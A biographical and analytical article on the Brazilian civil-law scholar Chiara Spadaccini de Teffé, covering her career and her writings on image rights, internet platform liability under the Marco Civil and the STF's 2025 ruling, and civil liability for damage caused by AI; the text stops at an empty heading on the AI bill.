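# Chiara Spadaccini de Teffé: career and writings on Brazilian civil law and technology

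## Education, teaching and research posts

Chiara Spadaccini de Teffé is a Brazilian scholar of civil law who has taught, researched and practised in Rio de Janeiro. Most of her work concerns when an internet platform must compensate someone for what its users post about them, who is liable when an artificial intelligence system causes damage, and on what terms companies and governments may use data about a person's health, sex life or face. She bases her answers on a way of reading private law that she learned at the State University of Rio de Janeiro (UERJ).

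### The legal ideas behind her work

Civil law here means the law between private persons, which covers contracts, property, family, inheritance and compensation for harm. The duty to compensate someone for harm is called civil liability. It is separate from criminal punishment, so a person can owe damages without having committed a crime.

Personality rights protect the person, including their name, image, honour, privacy and bodily integrity. Articles 11 to 21 of Brazil's 2002 Civil Code cover them. Unlike property, these rights stay with the person. A person cannot renounce their honour or sell it as they would a car, though a model can license a photograph.

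Those eleven articles are short, and Congress passed them before social networks mattered. The civil-constitutional method is one way to fill the gaps they leave. Its followers read all private law through the Constitution of 1988, above all through human dignity, which the Constitution names among the foundations of the republic. If the Code has no rule on a cloned voice, a lawyer of this school asks which solution best protects the person whose voice it is, and treats the Constitution as binding on the company that cloned it as well as on the state. The usual complaint is that dignity is a very broad concept. In a dispute over a satirical video, the person mocked can invoke the constitutional right to honour and the comedian the constitutional right to free speech, and the method alone does not settle which should prevail.

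The other distinction is between fault-based and strict liability, called "subjective" and "objective" liability in Brazil. Under fault-based liability, a pedestrian hit by a car normally has to prove that the driver did something wrong, such as speeding or looking at a phone. The fault can be intent, negligence, recklessness or lack of skill. Under strict liability, if a city bus brakes hard and a passenger breaks a wrist, the bus company owes compensation even if its driver drove perfectly. The passenger has to prove the injury and its link to the ride, and the company has only limited defences, such as force majeure. Under article 927 of the Code, strict liability applies where a statute provides for it, or where an activity by its nature creates risks for other people. Much of the Brazilian debate about damage caused by AI concerns the second ground.

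### Training

Teffé's *Currículo Lattes* (2023), a CV in the standard format of Brazil's national researcher database, is the fullest public account of her career. She generated it on 6 June 2023.

She took her law degree at the Federal University of Rio de Janeiro (UFRJ) between 2009 and 2013. Her final thesis, *O dano extrapatrimonial coletivo nas relações de consumo*, was about non-financial harm that a business does to consumers as a group. Guilherme Magalhães Martins supervised it, and she had worked on the subject since 2011 in a research project he led. In 2012 she won the student category of an essay competition run by Brasilcon, a consumer-law institute.

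Her official topic was consumer law, but she was already presenting on the subjects of her later work. In 2010, as an undergraduate, she gave a paper on personal data in online contracts, eight years before Brazil passed its general data protection law, the LGPD. In 2011 she spoke about harm to people on social networks. By 2013 she was presenting on the liability of internet providers under the Marco Civil, the Brazilian internet law that Congress passed the following year.

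Teffé studied for her master's degree at UERJ from 2014 to 2016. Her dissertation, *A tutela da imagem da pessoa humana na internet*, examines how courts should identify and compensate harm to a person's image online. Maria Celina Bodin de Moraes, one of the best-known scholars of the civil-constitutional school, supervised it, and Carlos Affonso Souza was co-supervisor. In these years Teffé also taught undergraduates civil liability, personality rights and privacy under Moraes, and helped with a research group on how the Superior Tribunal de Justiça, the highest court for ordinary federal law, decides image cases.

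She then did her doctorate, also at UERJ, from 2017 to 2022 under Gustavo Tepedino, another leading figure of the same school. Her thesis, *Dados pessoais sensíveis: uma análise funcional da categoria e das hipóteses de tratamento*, is about sensitive personal data, which the LGPD protects more strictly than other personal data. The examiners passed it with distinction and recommended publication, and her book on the subject came out in 2022.

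### Posts

From 2016 to 2018, while finishing her master's and starting her doctorate, Teffé worked full-time as a researcher at the Instituto de Tecnologia e Sociedade (ITS Rio), a technology-policy research institute in Rio de Janeiro. Her work included studies, legal opinions, short courses and court filings. In *Currículo Lattes* she lists four friend-of-the-court briefs from those years to the Supremo Tribunal Federal (STF), Brazil's supreme court for constitutional questions. The two from 2016 were for the cases about court orders blocking WhatsApp, the 2017 brief was for the case on a "right to be forgotten", and the 2018 brief was for the case on platform liability under the Marco Civil. Several people drafted each brief, so none is good evidence of her individual views.

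During this period, she also held a part-time post as substitute professor of civil law at UFRJ in 2017 and 2018, after passing the selection in 2016. She taught eleven classes over the two semesters of 2017, in inheritance, property, and private law and the internet. In 2017 and 2018 she also assisted Souza in a course on internet regulation at UERJ.

Since 2019 her main teaching post has been at IBMEC, a private university centre, where she has taught the general part of civil law, contracts, civil liability, and law and technology. By the end of 2019 she had supervised four undergraduate theses there, all on data protection, with topics ranging from consent in social-media terms of use to biased algorithms.

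Teffé returned to ITS Rio through its postgraduate course in digital law, which the institute runs with UERJ and CEPED, a UERJ centre for legal education. ITS Rio's *Professores* (2020), the course's staff list, describes her as a doctoral student and visiting teacher who had been a researcher at the institute. In 2021 she became the course's coordinator of research and publications. She has supervised final papers and run modules on subjects including the LGPD, personality rights and the liability of internet intermediaries. The staff in a later, undated list, ITS Rio's *Professores convidados*, are more varied than a law faculty's would normally be, and include an appeals judge, a public prosecutor, a computer engineer and the head of technology at the federal data protection authority.

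She joined the executive board of *Civilistica.com*, an online civil-law journal, in 2014 and translated two articles for it in her first two years. Between 2015 and 2017, she served on the examining boards for seven rounds of the national bar exam.

The latest dated source for most of her roles is the biography in Branco and Teffé's *Transformações Jurídicas no Contexto da Inteligência Artificial*, published in September 2024, and some may have changed since. At that point she was still coordinating research and publications for the ITS Rio course and teaching civil and digital law at IBMEC. She belonged to two committees of the Rio de Janeiro bar, one on data protection and privacy and one on civil law, the second for the 2022–2024 term. She also sat on two standing forums of the state's school for judges, one on freedom of expression and one on technological innovation in law. She practiced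 civil and digital law and consulted on data protection.

### The two data protection councils

ITS Rio nominated Teffé for the Conselho Nacional de Proteção de Dados Pessoais e da Privacidade (CNPD), which is why her CV is on a government website. The council advises the Autoridade Nacional de Proteção de Dados (ANPD), the federal authority that applies the LGPD. In 2018, Teffé and Mario Viola, a colleague at ITS Rio, had written the institute's proposal for creating a Brazilian data protection authority.

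On 30 May 2023 the ANPD invited nominations for 13 of the council's 23 seats, which go to outside organisations from civil society, research, employers' confederations, data businesses and labour. Each organisation had to document its candidate's qualifications, and Teffé generated her CV a week after the call. Leitão's *Voto nº 18/2023/DIR/NR/ANPD* (2023), the opinion on which the ANPD's directors voted, reports 72 candidacies, 15 of them from people seeking another term. The directors considered experience in data protection, how representative the candidates and their organisations were, and diversity of race, ethnicity, gender and region. In late July they shortlisted Teffé for the first of the three civil-society seats, along with Bruno Bioni of the research organisation Data Privacy Brasil.

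The directors could only shortlist candidates, because the president of the republic makes the appointments. President Lula appointed 42 full and alternate members on 25 June 2024, almost eleven months later. The CNPD's *Relatório de Atividades 2024-2025*, published in July 2025, lists Bioni among the civil-society members but does not list Teffé. The documents therefore support only that she was nominated and shortlisted.

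Teffé served on Rio de Janeiro's municipal data protection council, an advisory body that helps the city administration comply with the LGPD. She attended its first meeting on 4 December 2023, according to the Conselho Municipal de Proteção de Dados Pessoais' *Ata da 1o Reuniao do Conselho Municipal de Protecao de Dados Pessoais* (2024), and her biography of September 2024 describes her as a full member. Her membership has since ended, as she is not among the members the mayor appointed for 2025–2027 in the Prefeitura do Rio's *Decreto Rio "P" Nº 626 de 17 de novembro de 2025* (2025). Other people fill the seats held by ITS Rio and IBMEC, but this is weak evidence that she has left either institution, since an institution can change its delegate without changing its staff.

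### Collaborators and edited books

Teffé's co-authors mostly come from the UERJ civil-law programme and ITS Rio, and Souza belongs to both. He co-supervised her master's dissertation and is a co-founder and director of ITS Rio, where she then worked. They have written together about provider liability, fake news, the right to be forgotten and children's rights online. An undated RioMarket speaker page, *Carlos Affonso Souza*, also lists him as a professor at UERJ and a partner in the law firm Rennó Penteado Sampaio. Sérgio Branco, the other ITS Rio co-founder she works with most, also took his master's and doctorate in civil law at UERJ and was a partner in the same firm in 2024.

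Her other two UERJ supervisors also became her co-authors. She published with Moraes in 2017 on privacy and liability in social networks, and with Tepedino in 2019 and 2020 on consent under the LGPD. She and Viola wrote a study of the legal grounds for processing personal data under the LGPD, which appeared as an article in 2020 and then as a chapter in two editions of a treatise.

In 2017 Teffé sat on the board that examined Filipe Medon's undergraduate thesis at UERJ, on privacy and the WhatsApp blocks. Two years later they published the first of their joint texts on AI in company decisions. She has also written with Elora Fernandes on facial recognition and on children's data, and with Eleonora Ceia on police use of facial recognition in Rio.

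Teffé, Souza and Viola shared an office and often wrote together. If all three take the same view of a statute, their agreement should count for less as evidence of what Brazilian lawyers think than the agreement of three scholars who had worked separately.

By June 2023, her *Currículo Lattes* listed nine edited books, counting a second edition. Branco co-edited seven of them.

| Year | Title | Co-editors | Publisher |
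|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | *Privacidade em perspectivas* | Sérgio Branco | Lumen Juris |
| 2019 | *Cidades inteligentes em perspectivas* | Sérgio Branco, Victor Vicente | Obliq |
| 2020, 2nd ed. 2022 | *Direito e Mídia* | Anderson Schreiber, Bruno Terra de Moraes | Foco |
| 2021 | *Tecnologia e Sociedade* | Sérgio Branco | Obliq |
| 2021 | *Privacidade e proteção de dados de crianças e adolescentes* | Sérgio Branco, Elora Fernandes, Priscilla Laterça | Obliq |
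| 2022 | *Proteção de dados e tecnologia* | Sérgio Branco | Obliq |
| 2022 | *Inteligência Artificial e Big Data* | Sérgio Branco | ITS Rio |
| 2023 | *Inovação e tecnologias aplicadas* | Sérgio Branco | ITS Rio |

The subjects roughly follow developments in Brazilian law and technology, from privacy in the year of the LGPD to smart cities and children's data, and then AI. *Inteligência Artificial e Big Data* (327 pages) was the first of the group with artificial intelligence in its title and the first that ITS Rio published itself. Two of the others, *Tecnologia e Sociedade* and *Proteção de dados e tecnologia*, have subtitles that link them to the postgraduate course.

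The 2024 book also came out of the course. It has 18 articles, all by students, and is free to read, according to ITS Rio's *Legal Transformations in the Context of Artificial Intelligence*. The articles cover personality rights online, civil liability on the internet, AI, and innovation. One student asks whether the law protects a voice against audio deepfakes. Another discusses the digital "resurrection" of the singer Elis Regina, who died in 1982, and proposes widening the group of people entitled to defend a dead person's image. Other articles deal with leaked OnlyFans content, smart contracts and copyright in prompts.

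Branco and Teffé state in their introduction that each author alone is responsible for their article, so the articles don't show what Teffé herself thinks about deepfakes or prompts. Her influence is easier to see in the choice of subjects and some of the vocabulary. Two of the students build on the idea of the "electronic body" from the Italian jurist Stefano Rodotà, who held that a person's data deserve protection much as the physical body does. Teffé and Moraes had organised a series of conversations with Rodotà in 2015, while Teffé was writing her master's dissertation.

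## Image rights, intimate images and the liability of internet platforms

### The right to one's image

Teffé presented a paper on image rights in 2015, while working on her master's dissertation, and has kept returning to the subject since.

The Constitution protects a person's image separately from their honour and privacy, so a shop that displays a customer's photograph in its window without permission may owe the customer compensation even if the photograph is flattering. Article 20 of the Civil Code lets people stop others from publishing their image if publication damages their reputation or serves a commercial purpose. It makes exceptions for consent, the administration of justice and public order, but not for journalism. Read literally, the article would let a minister photographed taking a bribe suppress the picture because it damages the minister's reputation.

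Brazilian courts don't read it that way. In 2015, for instance, the STF held that biographers need no permission from the people they write about. Whether publishing without consent is lawful therefore depends heavily on weighing one right against another. Teffé (2018), in *Direito à imagem na internet*, calls this weighing delicate. The judge must decide which fundamental right should prevail in the particular case, in a way that protects human dignity and fits the values of the Constitution. She submitted that article in September 2016, the year she finished her dissertation. In 2020 she published a chapter on the criteria for weighing free expression against image rights, and a second edition followed in 2022.

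Teffé wants broad protection through both compensation and injunctions. On the internet, an injunction often matters more because compensation doesn't take a photograph out of circulation. Whether the victim must prove harm depends on how the image was used. If a company puts someone's face in an advertisement without permission, the victim need not prove any loss, under a rule that the Superior Tribunal de Justiça (STJ) adopted in 2009. Non-commercial cases, such as a meme or a humiliating video, are harder, and the argument is usually about how the publication affected the person's honour or privacy.

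Humour is one area where this weighing is difficult, and Teffé has written about it several times. Her *Currículo Lattes* lists two short pieces from 2017, one on whether anything goes in humour and one on who is responsible for its excesses, and a 2020 chapter with J. Almeida on humour and liability online. The press also interviewed her in 2017 about a notice from the presidential palace over memes. A platform can receive much the same complaint from a politician who dislikes a joke as from a private person humiliated by one, and it has to decide how to respond.

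### The two rules of the Marco Civil

The Marco Civil took effect in June 2014. It grew out of public opposition to a cybercrime bill, and an online public consultation in 2009 and 2010 drew more than two thousand comments. Teffé and Souza (2019), in *Responsabilidade civil de provedores na rede*, trace its liability rules to a principle of Brazil's internet steering committee that the law should target the people who do wrong online, not the means of access and transport. A company that only connects its customers to the internet is therefore never liable for what they post.

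By contrast, under article 19 as Congress wrote it, social networks and other "application providers" owe compensation for a user's post only if a court has specifically ordered them to make the post unavailable and they have failed to do so within the deadline and the technical limits of their service. This is fault-based liability, and the fault is disobeying the order.

Article 21 has a separate rule for material showing nudity or private sexual acts that is published without the consent of the people in it. If one of them notifies the platform and the platform fails to act diligently, it becomes liable without a court order. Copyright is also outside article 19, because Congress left it to a separate statute.

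Suppose a man posts a nude photograph of his former partner on a social network. She or her legal representative must send the platform a notice that identifies the photograph and allows the platform to check that she is entitled to make the request. Article 21 sets no fixed number of hours for removal, and Teffé and Souza approve of this because a reasonable time depends on the case and the technology. If the platform leaves the photograph up, its liability is "subsidiary", meaning secondary to that of the man who posted it. The STJ confirmed in March 2018 that this liability starts with the victim's notice.

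Suppose a neighbour posts a false claim that a shopkeeper sells stolen goods. If the shopkeeper reports the post, the platform can delete it under its terms of use, but under article 19 it isn't liable if it leaves the post up. The shopkeeper then has to go to court, and can use a small-claims court. The judge can order provisional removal before the case is over, after considering the public's interest in keeping the post available. If the platform ignores that order, it becomes liable. Teffé and Souza think, with some hesitation, that the shopkeeper would then have two separate claims to compensation, one against the neighbour for the accusation and one against the platform for ignoring the order.

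The order must also identify the post precisely, which in the STJ's case law means giving its web address. In 2017 the STJ overturned an order for Facebook to remove a video about a dead man and every copy of it on the site, because the family had not supplied the addresses. This requirement is hard on victims, who have to search for each copy themselves. One argument for it, which Teffé and Souza take from Justice Nancy Andrighi, is that a platform has less excuse for ignoring a precise order than a vague one.

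They are less sure about copies that appear after the judgment. One common proposal would only require the victim to send the platform the new address, since a judge has already assessed the material. But the same picture can appear in a new context, where whether it counts as the same content may be debatable. For example, a newspaper might reproduce the neighbour's post in a report on the shopkeeper's victory.

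### The argument over the court order

In *Responsabilidade dos provedores por conteúdos de terceiros na internet*, Souza and Teffé (2017) argue that article 19 determines when a platform is liable for third-party content. Contrary to a common misreading, it leaves platforms free to enforce their own rules without a court order. Souza and Teffé cite a São Paulo case in which the brewer Ambev asked the court to authorise Facebook to remove offensive posts, and the court replied that Facebook needed no authorisation. However, a platform that removes posts without a plausible reason can be liable to the user for its own conduct.

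Souza and Teffé's case for requiring a court order is mostly about incentives. If a platform can lose money by ignoring a complaint but loses almost nothing by deleting a lawful post, it will delete whatever people complain about. In their example, a hotel could soon get a guest's negative review removed just by telling the platform that the review was harming it. Anyone who sent a notice would in effect decide what is unlawful, which they regard as a judge's job.

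Teffé and Souza add that uncertainty about liability would push platforms to screen posts in advance, which would raise costs and discourage new services, and could amount to censorship. They give free expression a preferred position online, though not an absolute one. Their view hardly changed between the two articles, but in the later one they ask more of platforms that remove content on their own initiative. They say the platforms' reasons must be consistent with the Constitution, and the people affected should have a chance to respond.

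I think the article on image rights gives another reason for the same rule. If a judge has to carefully weigh rights against each other to decide whether a photograph is lawful, a moderator with a queue of complaints is badly placed to make that decision.

A nude picture posted without consent needs much less weighing, which makes the exception in article 21 easier to defend.

The critics' best argument is that a post can spread across the country in an afternoon, while a court may take weeks to issue even a provisional order. Claudio Godoy has argued that delay can make harm to privacy impossible to repair. Anderson Schreiber went further and called article 19 unconstitutional, partly because it gives property better protection than people: a defamed person needs a court order and a copyright owner does not. Rony Vainzof found the rule incoherent, because anyone who disobeys a court order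 already faces fines or prosecution. Teffé and Souza report all of these objections in a footnote. They concede that liability on notice would be quicker for victims, but they don't answer Schreiber's good comparison with copyright.

Article 19 also reversed the STJ's practice. Before 2014, the court mostly held platforms liable if they did nothing after a private notice, and in some rulings it ordered them to take a post down within 24 hours as a precaution and check the complaint afterwards. Lima (2015), in *A responsabilidade civil dos provedores de aplicação de internet por conteúdo gerado*, objects that the new rule contradicts both this settled case law and the strict liability of consumer law. The objection based on consumer law is weaker, because the STJ had already refused to apply strict liability here, reasoning that a site is not defective merely because it doesn't screen what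 its users post.

Something close to notice-based liability had therefore applied in Brazil for several years. If platforms had deleted hotel reviews wholesale in that period, that would be strong evidence for requiring a court order. Teffé and Souza's prediction is plausible, but they don't test it, since they work from judgments and legal scholarship and give no figures on wrongful removals.

In 2017 the STJ held that the date of publication determines which rule applies to a post. Victims needed a court order for posts published after the Marco Civil took effect, but only a notice for older ones. In that case, a man complained that a Facebook user had put the words "a good criminal is a dead criminal" on his picture, and that Facebook had ignored his notice.

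Teffé has defended or analysed this system in several other works, including two articles published in 2015. *Redes sociais virtuais* (Teffé and Moraes, 2017) examines how the Marco Civil protects personality rights on social networks. Her *Currículo Lattes* also lists a 2023 column on article 19 for the legal site Migalhas.

### What the STF decided in 2025

Two appeals brought the question to the STF. In the older one, Theme 533, Google contested an order to compensate a person whom users had insulted in a community on the now-closed social network Orkut. In Theme 987, Facebook appealed a ruling by a panel in Piracicaba, São Paulo state, that had declared article 19 unconstitutional and applied strict liability under consumer law. ITS Rio filed its 2018 brief in the Facebook case. Teffé and Souza hoped that the STF would uphold article 19.

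On 26 June 2025, by eight votes to three, the court held that article 19 was partially unconstitutional because it gave too little protection to fundamental rights and democracy. Until Congress passes a new law, the ruling extends the notice rule of article 21 to crimes and other unlawful acts, and to accounts reported as fake. A platform that receives a notice and wrongly leaves the material up can now be liable without a court order. The ruling rejects the central claim of both papers she wrote with Souza, that a private notice should not normally create liability.

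Defamation is the large exception, because the court kept article 19 for crimes against honour, while confirming that platforms may remove such posts on notice. The shopkeeper in the earlier example still needs a court order before the platform can be held liable, and so does the hotel if it complains that a review defames it. The example that Souza and Teffé used to defend the whole rule therefore falls under the part that the court kept.

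The woman whose photograph was leaked can still act by notifying the platform. She may also benefit from a new duty of care, which covers the mass circulation of certain serious content, including crimes against women, sexual offences against children, terrorism and incitement to suicide. Under this duty, a platform is liable if it systemically fails to prevent or remove such content. Missing a single post is not a systemic failure, but the platform must still act on a notice about that post. For paid advertisements, boosted posts and artificial distribution by bots, the court presumes the platform liable even without a notice, unless the platform shows that it acted diligently and within a reasonable time.

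These duties push platforms towards the kind of monitoring that Teffé and Souza warned against. On other points the ruling is closer to their views. It excludes strict liability, which they had opposed, and requires platforms to have a system for notices, due process for users and annual transparency reports. It also deals with copies much like the proposal they discussed. Once a court has found a post offensive, social networks must remove identical posts when notified, without a new lawsuit. The ruling doesn't resolve their doubt about when a copy in a new setting still counts as identical.

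The decision's practical effect depends on how platforms respond to notices about content other than defamation. A cautious company could still delete posts before assessing the complaints, which was the original worry. Users can invoke the court's procedural requirements, but only after their posts have been deleted.

### The right to be forgotten

The same conflict between a person's interests and public speech arises when the published facts are true but old. Supporters of a "right to be forgotten" argued that, after enough time, people should be able to stop others from bringing up painful episodes from their past. In 2016 Teffé and the civil-law scholar Fabiana Barletta described this right, in the title of an article, as "a possible expression of the right to privacy". The following year Teffé wrote with V. J. Padrão about applying the right to search results. She also reviewed Branco's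 book on memory and forgetting online, asking in the review's title how the competing interests could be reconciled.

Souza, Branco, Ronaldo Lemos, Viola and Teffé signed ITS Rio's 2017 brief in the STF's leading case on the subject. The case concerned Aída Curi, a young woman murdered in Rio de Janeiro in 1958. Decades later, TV Globo retold the crime in a television programme, and her siblings sued the broadcaster.

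The STF ruled against the family in February 2021, in Theme 786. It held that the Constitution is incompatible with a power to block true and lawfully obtained facts, in old or new media, merely because time has passed. The court added that judges should still examine abuses of free expression case by case, particularly where honour, image or privacy is at stake.

If forgetting is an expression of privacy, as the title of the article with Barletta puts it, part of the idea can survive this ruling. A claimant can no longer rely on the age of the facts alone, but can still argue that a particular publication invades their privacy or misuses their image. The ruling does not stand in the way of the woman whose former partner posted her photograph, because she objects to publication without consent, and that objection does not depend on how much time has passed.

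## Liability for damage caused by artificial intelligence

An AI system that learns from data can refuse a loan or misjudge a business partner without anyone having chosen that result, and sometimes its developers could not have foreseen it. In the platform cases, a person wrote the harmful post, and lawyers argue about whether the platform is also liable. Teffé discussed who should be liable for damage caused by AI in a 2017 article for the legal news site JOTA. In 2019, she and Filipe Medon published a chapter on company directors who base decisions on AI. *Responsabilidade civil e regulação de novas tecnologias*, an article they published in 2020, gives the fullest version of the argument. They submitted it in July 2019, so it probably reflects much the same thinking as the chapter.

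They take the ideas of compulsory insurance and development risk from a 2017 text of hers, apparently the JOTA article. Early that year, the European Parliament had suggested compulsory insurance for robots, similar to that for cars, perhaps with a fund for victims whom no policy covered. Teffé noted that such insurance would have to cover every possible source of harm in the chain, not only human mistakes. Development risk is the risk of a defect that scientific knowledge could not reveal when the product went on the market. Lawyers disagree about whether it should excuse the manufacturer.

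### The law they started from

Brazil had no general statute on AI in 2020. In May 2019 it had joined the OECD's principles on AI, under which developers and operators are accountable for the proper working of their systems. That December, the science ministry opened a public consultation on a national strategy. Neither step settled who pays when a system causes harm. Teffé and Medon therefore looked to scholars and courts to find answers in the existing rules.

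They think the prospect of paying damages encourages companies to build safer systems but can also discourage them from building or adopting new ones. In their conclusion, they call for a legal response that ensures that someone is responsible but, "above all", allows innovation. They don't expect the law to achieve this alone, and also recommend corporate ethics structures and more transparency about algorithms.

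They also think that the data matter at least as much as the algorithm. A hiring system that learns from a company's past choices can reproduce the prejudices behind those choices, even if no programmer wrote a prejudiced rule. Managers and employees often supply the data, so more people might be at fault. The LGPD lets a person request a review of a decision that a machine made alone, such as a refusal of credit, but in 2019 a presidential veto appeared to remove the guarantee that a human would do the review.

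Drawing on earlier scholarship, Teffé and Medon list eight candidates for liability: the owner of the intellectual property, the maker or designer, the seller, the operator, the owner of the device, its user, whoever trained the system, and the robot itself. They doubt that one answer fits every case. Liability depends largely on who was involved, what duties they had, and the system's type and autonomy.

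### The rules they compare

The usual starting point is article 927 of the Civil Code. No statute imposed strict liability specifically for AI, so a victim who could not prove fault would have to persuade a court that using the system was a risky activity under that article.

Teffé and Medon also consider an analogy with animals. Under article 936, the owner or keeper of an animal pays for the damage it does unless the victim was at fault or there was force majeure. A dog's owner can't avoid liability by showing that the dog had never bitten anyone, and by analogy the person in charge of an AI system would bear the risk of its unpredictable behaviour. Paulius Čerka and colleagues object that an AI system's processes are closer to human reasoning than to animal instinct. That may be true, but the modern justification for the animal rule is that whoever has the use of the animal should bear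 the risk, which doesn't depend on how the animal thinks.

Teffé and Medon hold that the Consumer Code's strict liability applies when a defect in an AI product or service harms someone in a consumer relationship. Article 12 of the code makes manufacturers and importers liable, regardless of fault, for harm caused by defects in design or manufacture and by inadequate information about a product's risks. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people may legitimately expect from it.

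It is hard to define a defect in a machine that learns. Juliana Campos, whom Teffé and Medon quote, distinguishes a robot that malfunctions from one that works as designed but still behaves unexpectedly. She sums up the second case with a Portuguese pun, *não é defeito, é feitio*, roughly "it's not a flaw, it's how it's made". If she is right, victims in the second case can't rely on product liability. David Vladeck proposes presuming a defect from the accident itself, so that the victim wouldn't have to explain how the system works internally.

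A related problem is whether a manufacturer can plead development risk, which the Consumer Code does not mention. Supporters of the defence say that nobody can legitimately expect a product to be safer than the best science of its day allows. Opponents reply that the consumer, who knows even less about the danger than the manufacturer does, would then bear all the risk. Teffé and Medon set out both views without choosing between them. In May 2020 the STJ rejected the defence in a case about a Parkinson's drug that had led a patient to gamble compulsively. Software that keeps learning after its sale is a harder case, because a court may have to decide whether the defect existed when the software was sold.

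Other theories would go further. In special cases, Fernando Noronha would drop even the need to prove causation, provided the harm was a typical risk of the defendant's activity. Under the "deep pocket" theory, whoever is best able to manage the risks of a dangerous activity acts as its guarantor, preferably through compulsory insurance. Teffé and Medon mention the idea of giving machines their own legal rights and duties, but don't endorse it.

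### Company directors

The article discusses companies that use AI for internal decisions, such as whom to hire, where to invest or which firms to deal with. A director can make a mistake by choosing an unsuitable system, giving it bad data, following its advice uncritically or ignoring its advice. Teffé and Medon imagine a company whose rules require an algorithm to approve its business partners. If a manager deals with a firm that the algorithm has rejected, and the deal goes badly, the manager may be liable for overriding the algorithm.

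Here they favour fault-based liability, which company law already provides. Article 153 of the Company Law of 1976 and article 1.011 of the Civil Code require directors to show the care that an active and honest person takes in managing their own affairs. Under article 1.016, directors at fault are jointly liable to the company and to third parties they harm. Article 158 of the Company Law protects directors from personal liability for ordinary acts of management, but not if they act with fault or intent, or break the law or the company's bylaws.

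Teffé and Medon follow Ana Frazão, a commercial-law scholar, who holds that a director remains responsible for decisions delegated to an AI system. The director must choose the system carefully and monitor it. Teffé and Medon compare this to taking expert advice, where a director may rely on an expert but must make sure the expert is qualified for the task. Frazão's examples of a breach are a company adopting an algorithm without knowing how it behaves and a company failing to check whether its pricing software is colluding with competitors' software.

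However, directors only have a duty to take care, so a director who has chosen and supervised the system properly is not liable for damage it causes. Teffé and Medon argue that stricter liability would make directors too timid and leave few people willing to do the job. The company also has a duty to organise itself so that it can control the risks it takes, and it can be liable for having no such controls.

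This standard is sensible for directors who can find out how a system works, but many can't because the supplier treats the details as a trade secret. Teffé and Medon want directors to know a system's limits and the factors it uses, and to demand more transparency while respecting business secrecy. They don't say what a director should do if the supplier refuses. Buying a different system may be the careful choice, but if every supplier refuses, the standard could either rule out such systems or excuse directors for not understanding them.

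### Who pays: an illustration

*Responsabilidade civil pelo uso* (2020) reports that an investor brought a claim against Tyndaris Investments over US$20 million lost by K1, the firm's autonomous investment system.

A supermarket chain buys an AI system that vets its suppliers. The system wrongly identifies a small dairy as a probable fraudster and recommends a replacement. A director follows the recommendation and warns other retailers about the dairy. The replacement fails to deliver, which costs the chain R$500,000. The dairy loses R$200,000 in sales to the other retailers.

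| Rule applied | The chain's R$500,000 | The dairy's R$200,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Fault-based liability, careless director | The director owes it to the chain | The director and the chain both owe it, but the dairy collects only once |
| Fault-based liability, careful director and company | The chain bears it | The dairy bears it |
| Strict liability for a risky activity, careful director | The chain bears it | The chain pays |
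| Strict product liability, development risk refused as a defence | The developer pays | The developer pays |
| Strict product liability, development risk accepted as a defence | The chain bears it | The dairy bears it, unless the chain is liable on another ground |

The director is probably careless if they never asked how reliable the system was and passed on its warning without checking it. A director who had tested the system, kept track of its mistakes and asked someone to examine the evidence against the dairy would have a good defence.

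Strict liability for risky activities helps only the dairy. The chain can't use it against its own director, whose liability depends on fault.

The last two rows cover a case in which a court applies the Consumer Code and the system had a defect that no test could have revealed when the developer sold it. It is doubtful that a court would apply the Code here, because a supermarket chain buying a business tool is not an ordinary consumer.

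### Where Brazilian lawyers disagree

Scholars disagree about whether using AI is a risky activity in itself. Anderson Schreiber reads the risk clause of article 927 as covering only highly dangerous activities, such as handling explosives or nuclear energy. He was writing about the clause in general, but his reading would leave much office software, including the supermarket's, under fault-based liability. Gustavo Tepedino, Teffé's doctoral supervisor, and Rodrigo da Guia Silva think it is right in principle to treat the widespread use of AI as risky, but they warn against doing so without thought and want courts to examine each activity and system.

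Teffé and Medon quote both views. They prefer deciding case by case, which is closer to the view of Tepedino and Silva. This seems right to the extent that "AI" covers both a program that sorts photographs and one that drives a lorry. But with this approach, neither the dairy nor the supermarket can know before a trial which rule applies.

In a 2019 text that Teffé and Medon quote at length, Caitlin Mulholland, a civil-law professor at PUC-Rio, suggests that development risk, which a manufacturer might raise as a defence, could instead be a reason to make the businesses that develop or exploit AI pay for harm. This would apply when an AI system caused the harm through its own learning, nobody could have foreseen the harm when programming the system, and no human can explain the decision. She bases this on social solidarity, the constitutional idea that society should share certain burdens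 instead of leaving them with the victim. Teffé and Medon also quote her warning that such liability could discourage investment in fully autonomous systems.

Mulholland's proposal is more convincing on unpredictability, at least for systems that many people use. A developer may be unable to predict which supplier its system will wrongly accuse, but it can predict that the system will accuse some of them, measure how often this happens in tests and set money aside, while the dairy can do none of this. Unpredictability is a stronger excuse for a new kind of harm that nobody had thought to test for, and the fear of discouraging innovation is most persuasive in such cases.

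Much also depends on who can prevent the harm or insure against it most cheaply. The developer can test the system before selling it, while the company using it can watch for errors and keep a person involved in serious decisions. Ugo Pagallo, whom Teffé and Medon also quote, argues that the person in charge of a robot is not always the one best placed to prevent the damage. The insurance scheme that Teffé described in 2017 would partly avoid the problem, because a victim could be paid before the businesses had settled who was to blame. But neither she nor Medon estimates the premiums, which insurers may find hard to set for systems with little history of claims.

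The broadest disagreement is about whether Brazil needs new liability rules. Tepedino and Silva argue that new technology doesn't necessarily require new legal solutions, because judges can usually find an answer in the values of the existing legal system. They consider legislation necessary only where judges can't. Mulholland (2026), in *A responsabilidade civil por danos em decorrência do desenvolvimento, aplicação e uso*, replies that the traditional rules deal poorly with harm whose cause is statistical and spread among many businesses. A victim may be unable to show how a system reached its decision, or which company caused the harm. She proposes presuming causation based on how likely a system is to produce that kind of harm.

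Her Brazilian example is a professional announcer who claimed that a shopping centre used his voice in an advertisement without permission. The advertiser replied that it had generated the voice with a Microsoft tool, and the trial judge dismissed the claim. In October 2024 the São Paulo appeals court annulled that judgment and ordered an expert comparison of the voices. It held that using a commercial AI tool doesn't free the user from the duty of care. Mulholland thinks the case confirms that judges are improvising where legislation gives no specific rule. The case can also support Tepedino and Silva, since the court reached a reasonable result with general rules. But the announcer still faces the problem of proof that worries her, because comparing the voices may not show whether the system was trained on his recordings.

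### The AI bill

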